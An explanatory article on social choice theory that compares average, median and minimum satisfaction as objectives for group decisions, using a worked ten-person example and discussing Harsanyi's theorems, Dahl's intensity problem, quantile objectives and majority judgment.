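# Choosing an objective for group decisions: average, median or minimum satisfaction

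## Satisfaction scores, three objectives and a worked example

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes based on its members' individual wants or beliefs, such as a family's choice of holiday or a legislature's choice of tax rate. Social choice theory studies these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models for turning individual inputs, such as votes or measures of welfare, into a collective result. The field began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival ways of counting votes, and took off in the twentieth century with the economist Kenneth Arrow's work.

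Some of the theory concerns voting, where people fill in ballots and a rule determines the winner, and some concerns evaluation, where a planner ranks the options by how good they would be for the people affected and may use more information than a ballot holds. Both require a decision about what counts as a good result for the group. An objective is a precise definition of that result. A group might aim for the highest average satisfaction, the highest median satisfaction, or the best result for whoever ends up worst off.

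All three objectives are in practical use. Group recommender systems, which suggest one film or travel destination to several people at once, have to merge the members' ratings. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) lists the mean, the median and the minimum among the standard ways of doing this. Designers of these systems call the minimum "least misery", on the assumption that a group is only as satisfied as its least satisfied member. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) uses either the average or least misery, depending on the make-up of the group. In theoretical computer science, *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) evaluates voting rules by both the sum and the median of everybody's results.

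### From a column of scores to one number

A satisfaction score measures how content one person would be with one option, here on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists call this "utility". We write uᵢ(x) for the score that person i gives to option x. The profile is the table of everybody's scores for every option.

Scores carry more information than a ranking does, and perhaps more than people can provide. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives the example of somebody who prefers chocolate to strawberries and strawberries to potatoes. That ranking is easy to accept, but scores of 20, 8 and 2 also imply how much stronger one preference is than another, and the person may have no definite view on that. Comparing one person's liking for chocolate with another person's liking for pumpkin pie is an even bolder step, and whether such comparisons make sense is a separate problem.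 The definitions below take the scores at face value and assume that everybody reports them honestly.

Each option has a column of scores in the profile, one per person. An objective reduces each column to a single number, and the group chooses the option with the highest number. The choice depends only on these scores, not on how an option came about or who deserves what. Endriss calls this the welfarist approach.

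For the average objective, with n people, the number is the mean:

average(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

The utilitarian rule is to choose the option with the highest mean, which also has the highest total because n is the same for every option.

The other two objectives need the column in order. Sort the scores for option x from lowest to highest and call them s₁(x), s₂(x) and so on up to sₙ(x). Then

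median(x) = sₖ(x), where k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down if necessary

minimum(x) = s₁(x)

At least half the group scores the option at or above the median, and at least half scores it at or below the median. With an odd number of people, there is one middle score. With an even number, there are two. Endriss takes the lower one, which for ten people is the fifth-lowest score, while statisticians often take the point halfway between them. The minimum objective is also called maximin or the egalitarian rule. Economists associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied the idea to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to satisfaction.

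The three objectives differ only in how much weight they give each place in the sorted column. In a group of ten, the mean gives every place a tenth of the weight. The minimum puts all the weight on the lowest place, and the median puts it all on the fifth. Endriss calls rules that use a single place "k-rank dictators". The dictator is a place in the sorted column, and different people may occupy it under different options. If two members swapped all their scores, the result under each of the three objectives would stay the same. Other weightings are possible, and so are other types of formula, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

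Endriss notes that the median and the average lead to similar judgements when scores spread evenly over the scale. Their judgements diverge when a group splits into blocs.

### Ten people and three options

In this example, a group of ten must choose one of three options. Six people form a majority and four form a minority, and everyone within each bloc feels the same about each option.

| Option | Each of the 4 in the minority | Each of the 6 in the majority | Mean | Median | Minimum |
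|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **5.2** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 4.2 | **7** | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Option A totals 4 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 52 points, option B totals 6 × 7 = 42, and option C totals 10 × 3 = 30, so their means are 5.2, 4.2 and 3. The median of ten scores depends on the fifth and sixth in sorted order. Under A, the sorted scores are six 2s followed by four 10s, so the fifth and sixth are both 2. Under B, they are four 0s followed by six 7s, so the fifth and sixth are both 7. Under C, every score is 3. Because the two middle scores are equal for each option, the median is the same under any convention for even-sized groups.

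Each objective leads to a different choice, and each choice has an obvious drawback. Under the average objective, the group chooses A, which six of its ten members rank last. Under the median objective, it chooses B, which leaves four members with zero satisfaction. Under the minimum objective, it chooses C, which gives everyone a score of 3, but the total is 22 points lower than A's.

These complaints alone do not settle the choice. A supporter of A can reply that, compared with B, each person in the minority gains 10 points while each person in the majority loses only 5. A supporter of B can point out that most of the group gets its favourite. C is the only option that gives everyone a score above 2.

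### Three meanings of "least dissatisfaction"

People often describe the aim as choosing whatever leaves the group least dissatisfied. That description fits several objectives. Dissatisfaction is a shortfall from some reference point, so the objective depends on which point the group uses and whether it minimizes the total shortfall or the largest one.

Measured from the top of the scale, person i's dissatisfaction with option x is 10 − uᵢ(x). The group's total dissatisfaction is 10n minus the total score. Since 10n is fixed, minimising total dissatisfaction measured this way is equivalent to maximising average satisfaction. In the example, A has the lowest total dissatisfaction at 48, compared with 58 for B and 70 for C.

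With the same reference point, we can instead minimize the largest shortfall, which is that of the most dissatisfied person. This shortfall is 10 minus the lowest score, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the lowest score. This is the minimum objective, and the choice is C.

The reference point can also differ from person to person. Let mᵢ be the score person i gives to their best available option. Their regret under option x is then mᵢ − uᵢ(x), the satisfaction they lose if the group chooses x instead of their favorite. In the example, mᵢ is 10 for each minority member (under A) and 7 for each majority member (under B).

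| Option | Shortfall from 10, minority / majority | Largest shortfall | Regret, minority / majority | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 8 | 8 | 0 / 5 | **5** |
| B | 10 / 3 | 10 | 10 / 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 / 7 | **7** | 7 / 4 | 7 |

A group that wants to minimize its largest regret therefore picks A, even though A gives six people a score of 2, lower than anybody's score under C. Those six could have had at most 7, so each of them loses 5 points under A. Each member of the minority loses 7 points under C, because they could have had 10. Regret measures how far people fall short of the best score they could have had, so the person with the most regret need not be the person with the lowest score.

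The idea has a long history in operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, introduced the "utopia point", the imaginary outcome in which every person gets his or her own best result at once. Here that would be 10 for the minority and 7 for the majority, which no option delivers. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, measured the distance between an actual outcome and the utopia point by a formula with a parameter p of at least 1:

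group regret = [(m₁ − u₁(x))ᵖ + … + (mₙ − uₙ(x))ᵖ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula adds up the individual regrets. The utopia point is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest total regret also has the highest total score, and the rule again matches the average objective. The ten people's best scores sum to 82, so the total regrets are 30 for A, 40 for B and 52 for C. As p grows without limit, only the largest individual regret matters. Combining a personal reference point with a concern for the largest shortfall therefore produces a new rule. Even then, the rule matches the minimum objective if everybody gives at least one option a 10, because each person's regret then equals their shortfall from the top of the scale.

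### The Pareto condition and the Condorcet winner

Two further ideas need less information than the objectives do. They use only each person's ranking of the options, without scores or comparisons between people.

Under the Pareto condition, one option is better than another if nobody is worse off under it and somebody is better off. The better option "Pareto-dominates" the worse one. Masthoff's *Group modeling* (2004) gives an example with three television viewers who rate programmes from 1 to 10. One programme has ratings of 9, 9 and 8, and another has 8, 9 and 6. The first and third viewers prefer the first programme and the second viewer rates both the same, so the first programme should come higher on the group's list.

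This condition is hard to object to, but it does little to narrow the choice. None of A, B and C dominates another, since every switch makes either the four or the six worse off. Endriss points out that giving everything to one person can also meet the condition, provided that this person always wants more.

The condition is still useful as a check on an objective. The average objective always passes, because a gain for one person with no loss to anybody raises the total. The median and the minimum can stay the same despite such a gain. Suppose an improved version of B gave the minority 5 instead of 0 and left the majority at 7. Four people would be better off and nobody worse off, but the median would still be 7, so a group comparing only medians would rate the two versions equally. Similarly, if C improved only for the majority, the minimum would stay at 3. Leximin, a refinement of the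 minimum objective, fixes this by breaking ties with the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option in two-way majority votes. In the example it is B, which the same six people prefer to both A and C. Option A, the choice under the average objective, loses to B and also to C, which the majority likes slightly better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts an option that ties some of its contests, while Masthoff's basic definition requires a majority every time. All the contests here end six to four, so B qualifies under either definition.

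A Condorcet winner need not exist. In the standard example, which Condorcet found, one third of a group ranks three options x, y, z in that order, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the remaining third ranks them z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two thirds to one third, so every option loses to another.

In the example, B has the highest median and is also the Condorcet winner, but this depends on the particular scores. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, uses three voters and two candidates to show that most voters can prefer the candidate with the lower median.

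Majority contests also record only which option a person prefers, not by how much. If the minority's score for A fell from 10 to 4, none of the two-way votes would change. Masthoff rejected the Condorcet winner as a standard for group viewing on similar grounds. If three viewers rate one programme 10, 1 and 10 and every other programme 9, 9 and 9, the first programme wins each contest by two votes to one and has the higher median, 10 against 9. But its mean is lower, 7 against 9, and so is its minimum, 1 against 9, because the second viewer strongly dislikes it.

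## Maximising average satisfaction

In the ten-person example, the average objective selects option A, which six of the ten people rank last. This is possible because the mean depends on total satisfaction, not on how many people prefer each option. Large gains for a few people can exceed the combined losses of a larger number.

### How a minority outweighs a majority

Suppose a group is considering a switch from one option to another. A minority makes up a share m of the group, and each of its members would gain g points. The rest, a share of 1 − m, would lose d points each. The switch raises the mean when

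m × g > (1 − m) × d

Rearranging this gives the share that the minority must exceed:

m > d / (g + d)

If people within a bloc feel differently from one another, g and d stand for the bloc's mean gain and mean loss.

Switching from B to A gives each minority member 10 points and takes 5 from each majority member, so A has the higher mean when the minority is more than 5/15, or one third, of the group. The minority of four in ten is large enough. With a minority of three, the gain would be 30 points and the loss 35, so B would have the higher mean. A can beat C with a smaller minority, because switching from C to A gives each minority member 7 points and takes only 1 from each majority member. The threshold is then one eighth of the group, so two people in ten are enough.

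Nobody can gain more than S points on a scale of length S, so setting g = S gives the threshold for a minority whose members gain as much as the scale allows, d/(S + d). With S = 10 and d = 1, this is 1/11, or just over 9%. In a group of 100, ten people who gain 10 points each outweigh ninety who lose 1 point each, by 100 to 90. If only nine people gain 10 points and the other ninety-one lose 1, the losses are larger, by 91 to 90.

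| Minority's share | Gain needed per minority member for each point a majority member loses | Loss per majority member that a 10-point gain can just balance |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.04 | 9.6 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 |

When people on both sides have the same amount at stake, g equals d and the threshold is one half, so maximising average satisfaction gives the same result as a majority vote. The results differ only when people on the smaller side have more at stake.

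Without an upper limit on scores, one person's gain can outweigh everyone else's losses. In a group of n people where each of the others loses d, that gain only has to exceed (n − 1) × d. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this as an objection to utilitarianism in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, so maximising the total would mean sacrificing everyone to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that such a being is "a deep impossibility", because its gain would have to exceed everything that the world's billions of people could lose, and nobody can imagine a life that good.

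A scale from 0 to 10 rules out the utility monster because nobody can score above 10, but it also hides any real difference in how much people can feel. Some versions of the rule go further and rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, which Karni and Weymark (2024) call relative utilitarianism.

### Many small gains against one large loss

Maximising the mean can also sacrifice one person for small gains to many others. Suppose 99 people would gain 0.2 points each from a change and one person would lose 10. The gains total 19.8 points, so the mean rises, even though one person drops from the top of the scale to the bottom and the other 99 may hardly notice. The mean would rise as long as more than 50 people gained 0.2 points each.

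Both problems arise because the total doesn't depend on how the points are spread. Two people with 5 points each count the same as one with 10 and one with 0. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, describe this as a complete lack of concern for the distribution of satisfaction. They add that the distribution of money still matters. If each extra pound adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, and people are otherwise alike, equal incomes produce the highest total satisfaction.

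Nozick's deeper complaint was that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, because no "social entity" exists that experiences both. A reply in *Reading Nozick* (1981) is that we can weigh gains against losses without believing in such an entity. We need only believe, as most people do, that a benefit for each of ten people is better than the same benefit for one, and that a great benefit for one person is better than a slight benefit for another. This is a good defence of weighing gains against losses, but not of simply adding them up, because somebody could accept both beliefs and still refuse to let 99 tiny gains outweigh one disaster. However, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that, under mild conditions, a rule that always protects the one person must sometimes impose large losses on many people for a tiny gain to one.

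### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for adding scores. In one of them, from 1953, a rational and sympathetic observer ranks the options while facing an equal chance of taking anyone's place.

In the example, the observer has a 40% chance of joining the minority and a 60% chance of joining the majority, so the expected score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 under A, 4.2 under B and 3 under C, the same as the mean scores. Because the observer is equally likely to take each of the n people's places, each person's score has a weight of 1/n. An observer who maximises the expected score therefore always ranks options in the same order as the average objective.

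*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out what the argument assumes. One option must be better than another exactly when the observer would prefer it. The observer must adopt each person's tastes as well as their place, so an observer who loathes opera cannot discount an opera lover's enjoyment. The observer must also follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

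Under that theory, the numbers come from choices between gambles. A person's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 10. Another outcome scores 7 if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

A number obtained this way may differ from a rating of how content somebody feels. If the scores in the example are ratings of contentment, a cautious observer might prefer C, which guarantees a 3, to B, which has a 40% chance of a 0. One way to model this caution is to add the square roots of the scores, which makes points near the bottom of the scale count for more. The totals are then about 21.1 for A, 17.3 for C and 15.9 for B, so A still comes first, but C now ranks above B.

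### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument does without the imagined observer. It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of prospects follows it too.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group. This is the Pareto condition applied before anyone knows how things will turn out.

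The group's ranking must therefore follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, which are numbers derived from each person's choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with two people, Ann and Bob. They set the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, and write V(a, b) for the value to the group when Ann has utility a and Bob has utility b. They scale the group's values so that V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

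Now compare two coin tosses. With the first coin, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. With the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 either way. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good for the group. Under expected utility theory, the value of a toss is the mean of the values of its two outcomes, and therefore

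½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Because V(0, 0) is zero, this simplifies to V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b), so the value of the pair is a sum with one term for each person.

It remains to find each part. By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a gamble with probability a of her best outcome. If Bob stays at 0 throughout, the group must be indifferent as well, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning works for Bob. Writing w₁ for V(1, 0) and w₂ for V(0, 1), the result is

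V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi did not state openly until 1992.

The coin tosses also show how the premises exclude concern about inequality. Suppose a and b are both 1. With the first coin, Ann and Bob end up either both at the top or both at the bottom, while with the second, one ends up at the top and the other at the bottom. A group that dislikes unequal results would choose the first coin, but the premises imply that the two are equally good. Some critics therefore accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

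Others reject expected utility theory for the group, following the economist Peter Diamond. If only one of two people can have a prize, and it would be equally good for either to get it, the theory implies that tossing a coin for the prize is exactly as good as handing it to one of them outright, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Even if all the premises hold, the theorem does not establish the average objective, because the weights w₁ and w₂ need not be equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people swap their levels of well-being.

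The other gap is that the theorem adds up utilities, whereas the average objective adds up satisfaction. The economist Amartya Sen raised an objection about this gap, which *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) lists among the theorem's unsettled questions. The two sums agree only if utility rises in a straight line with satisfaction. If utility is the square root of satisfaction, two people at 5 have a combined utility of 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have 3.2, although total satisfaction is the same. Adding up utilities of this kind gives prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

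Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point. To close the gap, people would have to be neutral about risks to their own satisfaction, so that a certain 5 is as good for someone as a coin toss between 10 and 0. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend it on the grounds that impartiality and the theorem together require everybody to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. That is a weak reason for such a strong assumption, since real people differ in how much risk they accept. The theorem does link risk to inequality, because anyone who accepts the premises and thinks it right for one person to be cautious about risks to their satisfaction must also give extra weight to the worse off in a group.

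### Leaving out people who are indifferent

Another argument for sums uses no probabilities but requires a condition called separability. If some members of a group would have the same scores under either of two options, the choice between the options must not depend on what those scores are. The economist Marcus Fleming, who proved the first theorem of this kind in 1952, pointed out that separability lets us ignore parts of the world we know nothing about and cannot change, such as Martians or people in the far future. Moulin notes that without it, the way to divide a resource among a few people could depend on how well off everybody else is.

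The average objective satisfies separability because an indifferent person adds the same number to both totals. The median objective violates it. Suppose three newcomers join the ten people and give both A and B a score of 10. The median, now the seventh of thirteen scores, rises from 2 to 10 for A and stays at 7 for B, so the median objective switches from B to A even though the newcomers are indifferent between them. The minimum objective also violates separability, because a single newcomer who scores every option at 0 makes all the minimums equal. Leximin satisfies it, because the newcomer adds the same 0 to every option and the remaining scores determine the ranking.

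Separability leads to addition because it makes it possible to measure everybody's gains with the same rod. Take a small improvement for Ann as the unit. Find the improvement for Bob that would be exactly as good, then the next improvement for Bob that would be as good again, and continue up his scale. Bob's first step can then serve to mark off further steps for Ann, and a third person, Cat, gets steps in the same way. Separability guarantees that the steps for any two people stay equivalent whatever the third person has. Every outcome then amounts to a number of steps for each person, and the better outcome is the one with more steps altogether. The argument needs at least three people, the Pareto condition and continuity, which means that tiny changes in scores never cause abrupt changes in the ranking. If the rule also treats everyone alike, then

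group value = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

where f is a rising function that converts scores into steps.

The argument so far does not require f to be linear. For example, f could be the score itself, which gives the average objective, or its square root, which favours the worse off. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, compare the separability argument with Harsanyi's other two. They find that when people's scores are fully measurable and comparable, all three arguments lead only to sums of transformed scores, and the transformations need not be the same.

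The more sharply f flattens, the more a gain at the bottom counts relative to gains higher up, and in the limit the ranking becomes leximin. No single f produces leximin exactly, because leximin is not continuous. For example, it ranks scores of 3 and 10 above scores of 3 and 4, but ranks 2.999 and 10 below 3 and 4.

Only three types of rule satisfy the Pareto condition, equal treatment and separability if the ranking must also stay the same whenever everybody's scores are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount. One follows the total whenever totals differ, one is leximin, and one is leximin's mirror image, which starts from the best-off person. This is a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, and Sakamoto (2024) gives a simple proof of it in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*.

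d'Aspremont and Gevers reach the plain sum by another route, in which the planner can compare people's gains but cannot tell who is better off. Such results depend heavily on what the planner is supposed not to know. Blackorby and colleagues call the information restriction that would give them the utilitarian rule arbitrary, and they quote Sen's worry that this approach confuses ethics with the limits of knowledge.

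People who care about relative position have reason to reject separability. Sakamoto compares the scores (10, 20, 90, 100) with (8, 30, 90, 100). The last two people have the same scores in both lists, so separability requires that replacing those scores with 1 and 0 leave the preference between the lists unchanged. Suppose a society gives the lowest score a weight of 0.7 and every other score 0.1. It prefers the first list, by 28 to 27.6. After the replacement, the first person is no longer the worst off, and the society prefers the second list, by 3.9 to 3.1. Someone who thinks it matters who is worst off will find this reversal reasonable.

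Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, study a class of rules for risky choices. Within that class, only the utilitarian rule and a special multiplicative rule meet the requirement that the satisfaction of people who have already died should not affect the choice.

### Dahl's intensity problem

Political scientists know the conflict between A and B as the intensity problem. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a majority that only slightly prefers its option should be able to override a minority that feels strongly. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate the problem with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have mild preferences, but Mr Smith, who is tired and could not keep his mind on bridge, has a strong one. If the other three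 all wanted bridge, maximising average satisfaction would rule it out as long as Mr Smith would lose more than three times what each of them would gain.

The case for siding with him is that a majority vote ignores how much the losers lose. Laslier considers an electorate in which 49% strongly prefer one option and 51% slightly prefer the other, and concludes that majority rule does not seem advisable there. Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds positively to changes in votes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But each vote in his theorem is simply for or against. The theorem shows that majority rule makes the best use of such votes, and leaves open whether a group with more information should use it. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in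 *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, take Dahl's problem as a reason to have voters grade candidates.

Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a commentary on Dahl's book, stresses that the minorities a political system protects are often the rich and powerful. Dahl's evidence included American judicial review, which he thought had reduced civil liberties more often than it had expanded them. The most famous example is the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans. This is strong evidence against giving certain groups a veto, but it bears less directly on maximising average satisfaction. An accurate total of satisfaction would have included the losses of enslaved people, which the court disregarded.

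A more direct difficulty is that institutions cannot observe how strongly people feel. The United States Senate gives small states extra weight whether or not their residents feel strongly, and Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Even if everyone were honest, the average objective would give a person who feels strongly about everything more influence than a calm person. Many people object to this in principle because they think that members of a group should have an equal say.

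In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan treat respect for majorities and respect for intensity of preference as equally important, and try to measure how much of each a voting rule sacrifices. They infer intensity from rankings using the Borda count, which with four options awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. In one of their examples, two voters rank option w third and x last, while another ranks x first and w last. Under majority rule, w beats x by two votes to one, but under the Borda count, x beats w by 3 points to 2. By their measures, following the majority sacrifices a third of the minority's intensity, (3 − 2)/3, and following the Borda count sacrifices half of the majority's support, (2 − 1)/2. Majority rule sacrifices less in this case, and also in expectation over all the cases they consider. This finding depends on weighting the two principles equally and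 on treating the distance between two options in a ranking as a measure of intensity.

### Repeated decisions and permanent minorities

Losing a single decision matters less if people take turns at losing. Suppose the group faces a choice like the one between A and B a hundred times, and the intense minority is drawn at random each time, so that each person has a 40% chance of being in it. Under the average objective, a person can expect 5.2 points per decision, or 520 in total. If the majority always gets its way, the expected total is 420. Only about 9% of people would end up with less than if the majority had always won, and that proportion shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. In such a group, people actually have the equal chance of being anyone that Harsanyi describes, so nearly everybody has a selfish reason to accept the average.

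The same reasoning supports majority rule when a group writes its constitution before anybody knows which side they will be on in later votes. If neither side is likely to care more than the other, letting the larger side win gives the highest expected satisfaction. Nitzan and Nitzan list this among the standard arguments for majority rule.

Neither argument works if the same people lose every time. If the blocs in the example never changed, a hundred choices of A would give each minority member 1,000 points and each majority member 200. The losers can also be a minority. Suppose seven people always want one thing and three always want another, and everyone scores 10 for winning and 0 for losing. Under both the average objective and majority rule, the seven get what they want every time, and after a hundred decisions the three still have 0 points. Nitzan and Nitzan cite earlier work by Eyal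 Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan, who warn that members of a permanent minority are likely to feel deeply alienated from the political system.

One remedy is to require more than a simple majority, although this favours the status quo. Another is Alessandra Casella's storable votes, which let people save votes for the decisions they care about most. If everybody gets one vote per decision, the three people in the minority can skip two decisions and cast nine votes in the third, enough to beat the majority's seven. This works only if the majority does not save votes too, and it helps most when some decisions matter much more to the minority than others.

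The average objective has no such correction. Each decision adds the same number of points to the running total whatever happened before, so people who lost before have no stronger claim. To account for past losses, a group has to apply a different objective to people's accumulated scores. If it added the square roots of those scores, the seven would win the first decision and the three would win the second, by 31.6 to 31.3.

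## Maximising median satisfaction

In the ten-person example, the median objective selects option B, which gives six people 7 points each and the other four 0. The majority prefers B in this case, but the option with the highest median is not always the one that most people prefer. Laslier (2012), in *On choosing the alternative with the best median evaluation*, showed that the objective maximises the lowest score within whichever half of the group is easiest to satisfy. Everyone else's scores have no effect on the result.

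### The half that is easiest to satisfy

If the four people who score an option lowest are removed from the group of ten, the lowest score among the remaining six is the fifth-lowest in the whole group, which is the median. No other six people can have a higher minimum under that option, because any six must include at least one of the five people with the lowest scores. The option with the highest median is therefore the one under which some set of six people has the highest minimum. The same reasoning applies to a bare majority in a group of any size.

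Under B, the six happiest people are the majority bloc, who all have 7. Under A, the six happiest are the four minority members with 10 and two majority members with 2, so the lowest score among the six is 2. Under C, everyone has 3. The group chooses B because no other option gives six people at least 7 each.

Laslier also describes the same search starting from the top of the scale. The threshold starts at 10 and falls until more than half the group reaches it under some option. At 10, only the four minority members reach it, under A. At 7, six people reach it under B, so the search ends.

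In both versions, how far the remaining people fall below the bar doesn't matter. If the four people with 0 under B had 6.9 each, the median would still be 7. How far scores are above the median doesn't matter either. If the minority's score for A fell from 10 to 2, A's median would stay at 2.

Maximising the median can produce odd choices even in a group of three. The Center for Range Voting's *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, which argues for choosing by averages, gives the example of three friends ordering a pizza. Two of them score pepperoni 9 and mushroom 8. The third, who cannot eat pepperoni, scores it 0 and mushroom 9. Pepperoni has the higher median (9 against 8), although mushroom has the higher mean (8.3 against 6) and the higher minimum (8 against 0).

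When a group splits into two blocs and everyone within a bloc scores the options identically, the median score of each option is the larger bloc's score, so the larger bloc always gets its favourite. A minority of 49% would lose even if its members had 10 points each at stake and the majority only 0.1. Under the average objective, a minority with that much at stake would win with only about 1% of the group.

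### Other quantiles

The same reasoning applies when the share left out is not half. A quantile objective leaves out a chosen share of the group and maximises the lowest score among the rest. Leaving out nobody gives the minimum objective, and leaving out the least satisfied tenth gives the 10th percentile. Laslier thinks it excessive to let one extreme person determine the choice for a large population, and mentions raising the income of the lowest decile as a more practical aim. Leaving out the worst result is sometimes normal, as when a professor grades students on their best five assignments out of six.

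In the ten-person example, the chosen option changes with the share. Option C has the highest score in each of the four lowest places of the sorted column, B in the fifth and sixth, and A from the seventh upwards. The group therefore chooses C if it leaves out three people or fewer, B if it leaves out four or five, and A if it leaves out six or more.

Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, interpret the choice of quantile as an attitude to inequality. If one option has lower scores at the bottom and higher scores at the top than another, a planner who judges options by a low quantile will reject it, while one who uses a high quantile will prefer it. Aversion to inequality grows as the quantile falls, and the minimum objective is the limiting case.

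They apply this to a British survey in which 1,200 people valued states of ill health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. In one state, a person cannot walk, wash or dress, and has moderate pain, anxiety and difficulty with everyday activities. In another, the person cannot wash or dress and has severe pain, but has only moderate trouble walking and no difficulty with everyday activities. Both states had a mean value of 0.228. The first had a higher median, at about 0.5 against 0.4, but at least a quarter of those who valued it considered it worse than being dead. At the lower quartile, the second state had the higher value. Fewer than 90 people valued each of these states, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a health service could easily face such a choice. Manski and Mullahy point out that clinical trials already use a quantile objective when they compare treatments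 by median survival time.

Quantiles, such as the median, require less precise scores than the mean does. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores, such as a square root, preserves the order within each column and the ranking of the medians. It can change the ranking of the means, as it did when square roots moved C ahead of B.

Neither Laslier nor Manski and Mullahy find anything special about the median. Manski and Mullahy leave the choice of quantile to the decision maker. Laslier objects that democracy means the participation of everyone, "not half of the population plus one".

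### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki nevertheless built a voting method, majority judgment, on the median. Voters grade every candidate in words instead of ranking them or giving them points. One scale of grades is Outstanding, Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. Voters answer a precise question, such as what kind of president each candidate would make, so that they understand the grades in roughly the same way. The candidate with the highest median grade wins.

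Balinski and Laraki call the median the "majority-grade" because a majority would resist any change to it, upwards or downwards.

With only seven grades, several candidates can have the same median. For example, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a median of Good in the 737 ballots that Balinski and Laraki analyse from a poll before the 2012 French presidential election.

| | Graded above Good | Graded Good | Graded below Good |
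|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | **45.05%** | 11.67% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 25.24% | 40.71% |

Majority judgment breaks the tie using the largest group of voters who disagree with the shared grade. Here that group is the 45.05% who graded Hollande above Good, so Hollande ranks ahead. If the largest group had graded one of the candidates below Good, that candidate would have ranked behind.

*Tie-breaking the Highest Median* describes other ways to settle such ties. One, the typical judgment, subtracts the share of voters below the median from the share above it, which gives Hollande 1.8 percentage points and Bayrou −6.7. Another, the usual judgment, divides this difference by the share of voters at the median. Hollande comes first under both rules.

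Grading candidates can produce a very different ranking from voting for only one. On the same ballots, Bayrou came fifth of ten as a first choice, with 9.1%, and Marine Le Pen came third, with 17.9%. Under majority judgment, Bayrou came second, and Le Pen came eighth because almost 48% of the voters graded her To Reject.

Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, denies that the method leaves out half the voters. The median is the lowest grade in the upper half, but it is also the highest grade in the lower half, so by Laslier's reasoning the method would neglect everybody. Balinski adds that the middle moves whenever a voter arrives or leaves, and can move when a voter changes a grade.

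Both descriptions of the median are correct, and each voter helps determine the median. But a person already below the median cannot change it by becoming less satisfied. If the aim is to choose well for the people concerned, this is a serious omission, and Balinski's reply does not remove it.

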